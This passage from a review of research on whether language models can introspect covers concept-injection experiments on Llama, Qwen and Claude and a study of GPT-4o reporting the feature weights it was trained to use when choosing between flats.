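Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to anything irregular would explain these results. They couldn't test the Claude models because people outside Anthropic can't access the models' activations. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude could copy a sentence correctly while also naming a concept injected at the same point, which is some evidence that it does better. So it is too early to extend the result from Llama and Qwen to Claude.

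In March 2026, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued, as Singh and colleagues summarise it, that models can detect that something unusual has happened but cannot identify the injected concept. If so, a model's report could warn of something unusual, but it could not help predict what the model will do next.

The condition about second-order computation is harder to test. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. The rule might always be right without representing the activations as its own states, so accuracy cannot show whether a system meets the condition. The condition matters more for whether models introspect in the strong sense that some philosophers intend than for self-understanding, because a report from such a rule could still help the system predict its own failures. The rule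 falls short of self-understanding because it answers only one question.

Results may differ for newer models, since the most capable models in Lindsey's experiments generally did best. None of these studies tested the self-knowledge of a model released since mid-2026. Karvonen and colleagues used Claude Fable 5, released in June, only to look for better ways to use the tools that read Gemma's activations.

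### Reporting preferences learned in training

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe how they weigh features when making choices. They trained versions of GPT-4o to choose between pairs of options, such as two flats, according to randomly generated weights. The weights might make natural light three times as important as quiet surroundings. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When asked afterwards how much each feature mattered to them, the models answered fairly accurately, and further training made their answers more accurate.

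The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense about flats, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's participants seem to have used common sense to explain their choices. That does not make the models' knowledge privileged, because anyone with the same training examples could calculate the weights from the choices. Singh and colleagues note that Plunkett's team also accepted that the models might be reporting stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing their decisions as they made them.

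Even so, these reports come closer to self-understanding than detecting an injected concept does. Someone who knows how heavily the model weighs each feature of a flat can explain why it preferred one flat and predict what it would choose if the other became quieter. It is still uncertain whether the model's report depends on the weighting that produces its choices. Lindsey's second criterion suggests a test in which a researcher could alter the weighting inside the network and check whether the report changes with the choices or still describes the old preferences.
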